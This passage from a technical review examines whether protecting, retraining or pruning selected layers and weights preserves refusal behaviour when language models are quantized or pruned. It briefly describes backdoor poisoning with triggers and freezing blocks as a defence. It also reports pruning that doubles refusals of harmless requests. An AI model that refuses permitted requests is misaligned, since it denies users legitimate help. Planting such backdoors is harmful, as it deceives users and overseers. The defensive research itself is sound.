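1. Score all 224 matrices in the blocks on one set of clean and attacked reviews, and keep a separate set of 1,000 reviews for testing.
2. Choose matrices that hold 10% of the blocks' weights and leave them uncompressed. Compress the rest to two-thirds of their size, so that every version keeps 70% of the weights.
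3. Make one version that spares the highest-ranked matrices, one that spares the lowest-ranked, and 20 that spare random sets.
4. Add three rivals with the same total size: equal compression everywhere, a ranking by clean accuracy, and a schedule that spares early blocks.
5. Attack each of the 25 models from scratch, and record its clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

The budget has to be measured in weights, not matrices, because an MLP matrix in LLaMA-2 7B is 2.7 times as large as an attention matrix. Ten percent of the weights is about 14 MLP matrices or 38 attention matrices. The random sets should also have roughly the same mix of module types and depths as the highest-ranked set. Otherwise, better results for the highest-ranked set might only show that sparing down_proj matrices, or early blocks, helps.

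Generating new attacks against the models being tested avoids the problem with AdvGLUE++, whose attacks targeted other models. The researchers should also compare attack success only on reviews that all the models classify correctly before the attack.

If the scores were useless, the highest-ranked version would beat all 20 random ones only about 5% of the time. With 1,000 reviews, a 5-point difference between two models' accuracy under attack would be a little over twice its standard error. At 100 queries per review, the attacks would take about 2.5 million forward passes on short texts.

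The ranking would be useful for robustness if leaving the highest-ranked matrices uncompressed gave the best accuracy under attack while clean accuracy stayed about the same across versions. If it raised both accuracies equally, the scores would only have identified matrices that the model needs for everything, and the clean-accuracy ranking would probably work as well. If leaving the lowest-ranked matrices uncompressed worked best, that would suggest attribution sensitivity misses layers like module C in the toy classifier.

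Another useful step would be to repeat the test after fine-tuning every version on attacked reviews. If the differences between versions then disappeared, as they largely did between pruning criteria in image models, the ranking would matter only to engineers who can't afford to retrain.

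## Does protecting selected layers or weights keep a compressed model safe?

Protecting selected parts of a model can restore much of the refusal behaviour that compression damages, but it is rarely clear that choosing those particular parts caused the improvement. Keeping any 60% of the weights at full precision should reduce the damage, so a study has to compare the selected parts with random parts of the same size to show that its method has found the ones responsible for safety. The most direct comparison, on a model that handles images and text, found no difference. The clearest success was in a Qwen model, where protecting the first two blocks prevented nearly all the damage, but those blocks seem to matter for everything the model does.

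### Keeping critical weights at full precision

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, keep the weights that matter most for safety and fairness at 16 bits and quantize the rest to 4. For safety, the score of a weight θ is

SafeScore(θ) = I_safe(θ) − β · I_gen(θ)

I_safe is the average squared gradient of the loss on harmful requests, I_gen is the same average on ordinary instructions, and β is usually 1. Each average uses 128 examples. A similar fairness score uses pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. The method adds the safety and fairness scores and protects the weights with the highest totals.

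A squared gradient, I, suits quantization because, under common assumptions, rounding a weight by a small amount e raises the expected loss by about ½ · I · e². Subtracting I_gen from I_safe is meant to exclude weights that matter for everything. A weight A with an I_safe of 5 and an I_gen of 4 scores 1, while a weight B with values of 2 and 0.5 scores 1.5, so the method protects B first even though the safety loss is more sensitive to A.

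Al Hakim and colleagues compared this score with SNIP, the weight-times-gradient score. The table shows attack success, the percentage of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer, for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of requests:

| Weights kept at 16 bits | Average bits per weight | Do-Not-Answer, new score | Do-Not-Answer, SNIP | HEx-PHI, new score | HEx-PHI, SNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
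| 60% | 11.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| 40% | 8.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| None | 4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that their score works better, especially for fairness, but the safety results are evenly split. At every size, SNIP is safer on Do-Not-Answer and the new score is safer on HEx-PHI, where the gaps are three, three and eight requests out of 300. At 60%, changing β from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 moved attack success on Do-Not-Answer by about a point, more than the gap between the two scores.

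A bigger problem is that protection had no damage to repair, because the fully quantized Llama was already as safe as the original on both tests. In 11 of the 12 results for protected versions, attack success was lower than in both the original and the fully quantized model, which preserving the original weights can't easily explain. The gap is very large in other languages. In Korean, the original model gave safe answers to 15% of harmful requests, the quantized model to 10%, and the version with 60% protected to 66%. The original had answered 58% of these requests with nonsense or something irrelevant, and at least 24 percentage points of the protected version's gain over the original must come from those requests. Protection therefore seems to have changed how the model handles Korean, and not only whether it refuses.

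Gemma-7B gives a fairer test because quantization did harm it, raising attack success on Do-Not-Answer from 5.4% to 8.0%. Protecting 60% of the weights lowered attack success to 6.6%, which reversed 56% of the increase. Protecting a random 60% would do about as well if the damage is proportional to the number of weights quantized.

Al Hakim and colleagues reversed the fairness score in Gemma, so that the method protected weights that matter for general ability but not for fairness. This was the closest they came to testing random weights, which they did not do. On a fairness scale where 100 is ideal, the original model scored 66.8, the quantized model 66.0, the protected model 66.5 and the reversed version 64.9. This suggests that the choice of weights makes some difference. Oddly, though, keeping 60% of the weights intact in the reversed version gave a worse result than quantizing all of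 them. The test also covered only one model and didn't measure safety.

The method also uses a lot of memory. Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits leaves the model at 70% of its original size, compared with 25% for ordinary 4-bit quantization. Storing all of Llama's weights in 8 bits takes less space and doesn't require choosing which weights to protect. It gave attack success rates of 5.6% and 8.7% on the two tests, slightly below the original model's.

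### Retraining the critical weights

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, repair a model after quantization instead of protecting it beforehand:

1. Give the same prompts to the original and the quantized model, and label the original's answers as preferred.
2. Compute the SNIP score of every weight in the quantized model and select the highest-scoring share.
3. Train the selected weights to favour the preferred answers, using a standard method called direct preference optimization (DPO), and leave the others unchanged. Select again every 1,000 steps, because the scores change during training.

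They varied the share of weights that the training could update in a 4-bit LLaMA-2 7B Chat, whose attack success had been 0.3% before quantization:

| Weights updated | Attack success | GPU hours | Answer quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |

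Chen and colleagues cite the rise from 1.6% to 42.2% as evidence that identifying the critical weights is essential, but it shows only that training works. The model with 42.2% was untrained, and the model with 1.6% was trained without selecting weights. The intermediate rows are more informative, since updating 20% of the weights achieved 70% of the possible reduction and updating 40% achieved 90%. But updating a random 20% might have done the same, because fine-tuning can often change a model's behaviour through a small part of its weights.

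Chen and colleagues wanted to leave most weights unchanged so that the model would stay useful, but the table also shows that answer quality was highest when they updated all of them. Selecting weights did save time. In another comparison, ordinary DPO reached about the same safety as Q-resafe (1.5% against 1.6% in one quantized model, and 2.4% for both in another) but took three to eight times as long.

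Another experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence for protecting selected weights. Chen and colleagues skipped the training, kept the critical weights at 16 bits and quantized the rest to 4. They attacked the models by varying the sampling settings, such as the amount of randomness. Averaged over six settings, the attack success rate for LLaMA-2 was 24.6% at full precision, 36.4% after ordinary quantization and 25.0% with the critical weights protected. The corresponding averages for Gemma-7B were 9.7%, 15.9% and 10.3%.

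Protection thus repaired 97% of the damage in LLaMA-2 and 90% in Gemma. The default is to protect 60% of the weights. If damage is proportional to rounding error, protecting a random 60% would be expected to repair only 60% of it. But if a refusal fails only when the total rounding error passes some threshold, removing 60% of the error anywhere could save nearly every refusal. Repeating the test with random sets of weights would show whether it matters which weights are protected.

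### Choosing what fine-tuning may change

Restricting training to selected weights is an older idea than these methods. *ROSE* (2022) used it to defend language models against attacks on text. It fine-tunes a pretrained model but filters out updates that seem to make the model fragile, which improved accuracy under attack on several tasks. ROSE is not a compression method, but engineers often fine-tune a model after compressing it, so the same question arises.

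Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, select whole blocks without using gradients. They look for depths at which the model's representations change abruptly, using CKA to compare each block with its neighbours:

δ_l = average of CKA(X_l, X_{l+j}) over the k blocks on either side

Here X_l holds the last-token vectors for a batch of texts after block l. A low δ_l means the representation is changing quickly at that depth. In LLaMA-2 7B Chat, this happens between the 8th and 14th blocks, almost the same blocks that Li and colleagues called safety layers. The approach is "spectral" because shifts in the top three principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, explain most of the change.

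These blocks are also the ones that fine-tuning alters most. Liu and colleagues tested this by restoring the original weights in a few neighbouring blocks of fine-tuned models at a time and measuring how much the loss rose. In LLaMA-2 7B Chat, the rank correlation between δ and the loss was between −0.84 and −0.88 on five datasets. In the Base model, it was much weaker, between −0.31 and +0.15, so the pattern may depend on earlier instruction training.

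Liu and colleagues then used the critical blocks to defend against backdoors, which an attacker plants by adding training examples that teach the model to misbehave when a certain trigger appears in its input. Freezing these blocks during fine-tuning cut the success of the attacks by up to 40%. But this could happen even if the blocks had no special connection to safety, because freezing any blocks leaves fewer weights that training on the poisoned examples can change, and freezing the blocks that normally change most should have a particularly large effect. When Lee and colleagues froze the safety layers during fine-tuning on purely harmful data, freezing the same number of blocks elsewhere worked about as well.

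### The critical layer moves from model to model

Engineers can also compress the key-value cache, where a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so it doesn't have to recompute them. Compressing the cache leaves the weights unchanged but adds rounding errors to attention. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested how this affects refusals in eleven models. They measured the flip rate, the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance.

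To locate the damage, they quantized the cache of one block to 3 bits, kept all the others at 16 bits, and measured the flip rate. They repeated this for every block and called the one with the most flips the critical layer. Counting blocks from 0, they found:

| Model | Number of blocks | Critical layer | Flip rate from that block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 0 | 68.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 1 | 5.4% |
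| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | 3 | 19.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 3 | 34.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 31 | 23.5% |

In Yi, 33 of the 48 blocks each flipped more than 10% of refusals, as did 19 of the 32 blocks in Mixtral-8x7B. Xu and colleagues write that no block dominates in Mixtral and give a peak of 21.9%, but one of their tables lists 67.3% for block 11, so it is uncertain whether one block dominates. The critical layer also varied within the Qwen family. It was block 0 in the 7B model and block 4 in the 72B model. An engineer therefore can't assume that different models need the same block protected.

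Keys mattered much more than values. Quantizing only the keys caused 76% to 102% of the damage in eight of the nine main models. This fits the fairly high attribution sensitivity of k_proj in LLaMA-2 13B, although that ranking used attacked text and this experiment used rounding errors.

Xu and colleagues also looked inside the critical layer. Simple quantization uses one step size for all the channels (the separate entries of the key or value vectors), so the widest channel range determines that size. Three bits divide the range into seven steps, so if one channel spans 70 units, each step is 10 units wide, and a channel that spans only 5 units loses nearly all its information. Giving the small channel its own scale reduces its step to about 0.7 units.

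They measure how much this helps with Per-Channel Reduction:

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with a scale for each channel) / (flip rate with one shared scale)

The geometry suggests when it should be high. Rounding error grows with the square of the step, so separate scales should remove a share of the error equal to

1 − (average of R_c² over the safety channels) / R²

where R_c is a channel's range and R is the widest range in the layer. If the safety channels span 5 units and the widest spans 70, the share is 99.5%. If the safety channels span 65 units themselves, it is only 14%. In the experiments, PCR was 100% in Gemma-2 and 54.5% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where separate scales would still leave a flip rate of about 31%.

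In practice, giving every channel its own scale takes extra storage, so the proposed remedy shares one scale among 64 neighbouring channels. Xu and colleagues compared it with keeping two blocks at 16 bits, either blocks 0 and 1 or two chosen by their attention patterns. These are the flip rates on 520 harmful requests:

| Model | Bits | No protection | Blocks 0 and 1 | Two blocks chosen by attention | Scales for groups of 64 |
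|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% | 10.4% | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 92.0% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 2.7% |

The Qwen result is the strongest evidence in these studies for choosing which layers to protect. Protecting blocks 0 and 1 prevented nearly all the flips, while protecting blocks 5 and 22 prevented almost none. A random pair of blocks would include block 0 one time in 14, so this selection would almost certainly work better than a random one.

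However, quantization had broken Qwen in general. Even at 6 bits, its perplexity rose about 1,800-fold and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. Protecting the first blocks probably rescued the whole model, including its refusals. In Mistral, 4-bit quantization damaged refusals while perplexity rose by only 3%, so the damage was much more specific to safety. There, protecting the three layers that the scan identified as most critical left a flip rate of 13.7%, worse than the simple default of protecting blocks 0 and 1.

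Finer scales did better in Mistral and Gemma, but they apply to every block, so their success isn't evidence for selecting layers. They add about 3% to the size of the cache. Xu and colleagues put the overhead of protecting two of Qwen's 28 blocks at 7%, but that is the share of blocks protected. Storing those two blocks in 16 bits instead of 4 makes the cache about 21% larger. For Phi-3.5-mini, they recommend protecting 15 of 32 blocks and storing the rest in 3 bits, which would make the cache three times the size of one stored entirely in 3 bits.

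### Random components did the same damage

In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared selected parts with random ones, which most of this work does not do. They used LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which combines an image encoder, a language model and a projector that converts the image into vectors the language model can use. Each of their 420 harmful inputs had a harmless counterpart, so they could use activation patching to score how much each component affects whether the model refuses or complies. The projector scored highest, followed mostly by attention in blocks 13 to 16 and the MLPs in blocks 17 and 19.

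They then pruned half the weights in the 30 highest-scoring components, and did the same for ten random sets of 30. The last column divides the fall in refusals by the number of components pruned, assuming that pruning the whole model covers the same 81 components:

| Components pruned | Coherent refusals | Incoherent answers | Points of refusal lost per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | – |
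| Projector only | 35.8% | 1.0% | 3.2 |
| 30 highest-scoring | 32.5% | 2.1% | 0.22 |
| 30 random (average) | 32.6% | 2.2% | 0.21 |
| The other 51 | 27.7% | 12.6% | 0.22 |
| Whole model | 22.0% | 22.0% | 0.21 |

The high-scoring components were no more important to refusal than random ones. This comparison is slightly imprecise because a random 30 of the 81 components would include about 11 of the high-scoring ones. But pruning the 51 low-scoring components, which include none of them, caused the same loss of refusals per component as pruning the high-scoring ones. The number of components pruned predicted the loss of refusals in this experiment, regardless of their patching scores.

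The projector may be an exception. Elluru and colleagues remark that pruning it alone preserved refusals best, despite its high score. But that compares pruning one component with pruning 30 or more, and pruning the projector did by far the most damage per component. However, the loss was only about 13 of 420 answers, so it could be partly chance.

Elluru and colleagues explain the result by saying that refusal depends on a pathway distributed over the middle layers, which tolerates damage to selected parts but fails when the damage accumulates. Such redundancy is plausible, since *The Hydra Effect* showed that one attention module can partly compensate for the loss of another. But if components in the two groups compensated for each other, pruning both groups should reduce refusals by more than the sum of pruning each. Pruning them separately reduced refusals by 6.5 and 11.3 points, or 17.8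 in total, and pruning the whole model reduced them by 17.0. For refusals, this looks more like damage spread evenly over the network than like the loss of components that back each other up. The rise in incoherent answers does fit redundancy, because they reached 22.0% when the whole model was pruned, compared with 14.7% for the two groups added together.

The type of intervention could also explain the result. Patching replaces a component's whole output, while this pruning method removes the half of the weights that contributes least. A component could be essential to refusal and still work well enough with half its weights. The pruning test is more relevant to compression, and its result gives no reason to spare the 30 components that patching identified. However, a difference would have been hard to detect, because the intact model refused only 39% of the inputs. Many of the inputs pair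 a harmful image with a neutral question, and the model usually just described the image.

### Removing weights to make a model safer

If some weights produce harmful answers, pruning them could make a model safer as well as smaller. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, score each weight by its size times the activity of its input, measured separately while the model writes unsafe and safe answers. They divide the unsafe score by the safe one:

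I = S_unsafe / (S_safe + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The weight's size appears in both scores and almost cancels. The ratio therefore depends mainly on whether the weight's input is more active during unsafe answers, and it needs no gradients. The method ranks the modules by their highest-scoring weights, prunes 10% of the weights in a chosen module, recomputes the scores and repeats until it has removed about 3% of the model.

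In Mistral-7B, this cut unsafe answers from 22.8% to 1.2%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 22.7% to 46.0% and lowered answer quality from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. In an 8-bit version of the same model, unsafe answers fell from 20.7% to 3.8% and refusals of harmless requests rose from 21.0% to 41.0%. Refusals of harmless requests rose less in the 23-billion-parameter Mistral-Small, from 16.3% to 24.3%, while unsafe answers fell from 15.8% to 3.8%.

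Choosing which modules to prune mattered. When Si and colleagues instead removed 3% of the weights evenly across the model in a single step, 11.2% of answers were still unsafe and answer quality fell sharply to 2.70. Part of the difference between the two approaches may come from recomputing the scores after each step, which also helped when GradMAP removed whole blocks from LLaMA-2.

It is less clear that the pruned weights stored unsafe behaviour. Si and colleagues found that the pruned model could still recognise unsafe requests and that pruning had mainly shifted its output towards refusing. The rise in refusals of harmless requests fits that account. Si and colleagues located the effect mostly in the attention output projection and the second part of the MLP, which probably correspond to o_proj and down_proj. In the LLaMA-2 ranking, down_proj was among the more sensitive module types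 and o_proj was last, so an engineer using attribution sensitivity to choose where to prune would have treated the two very differently.
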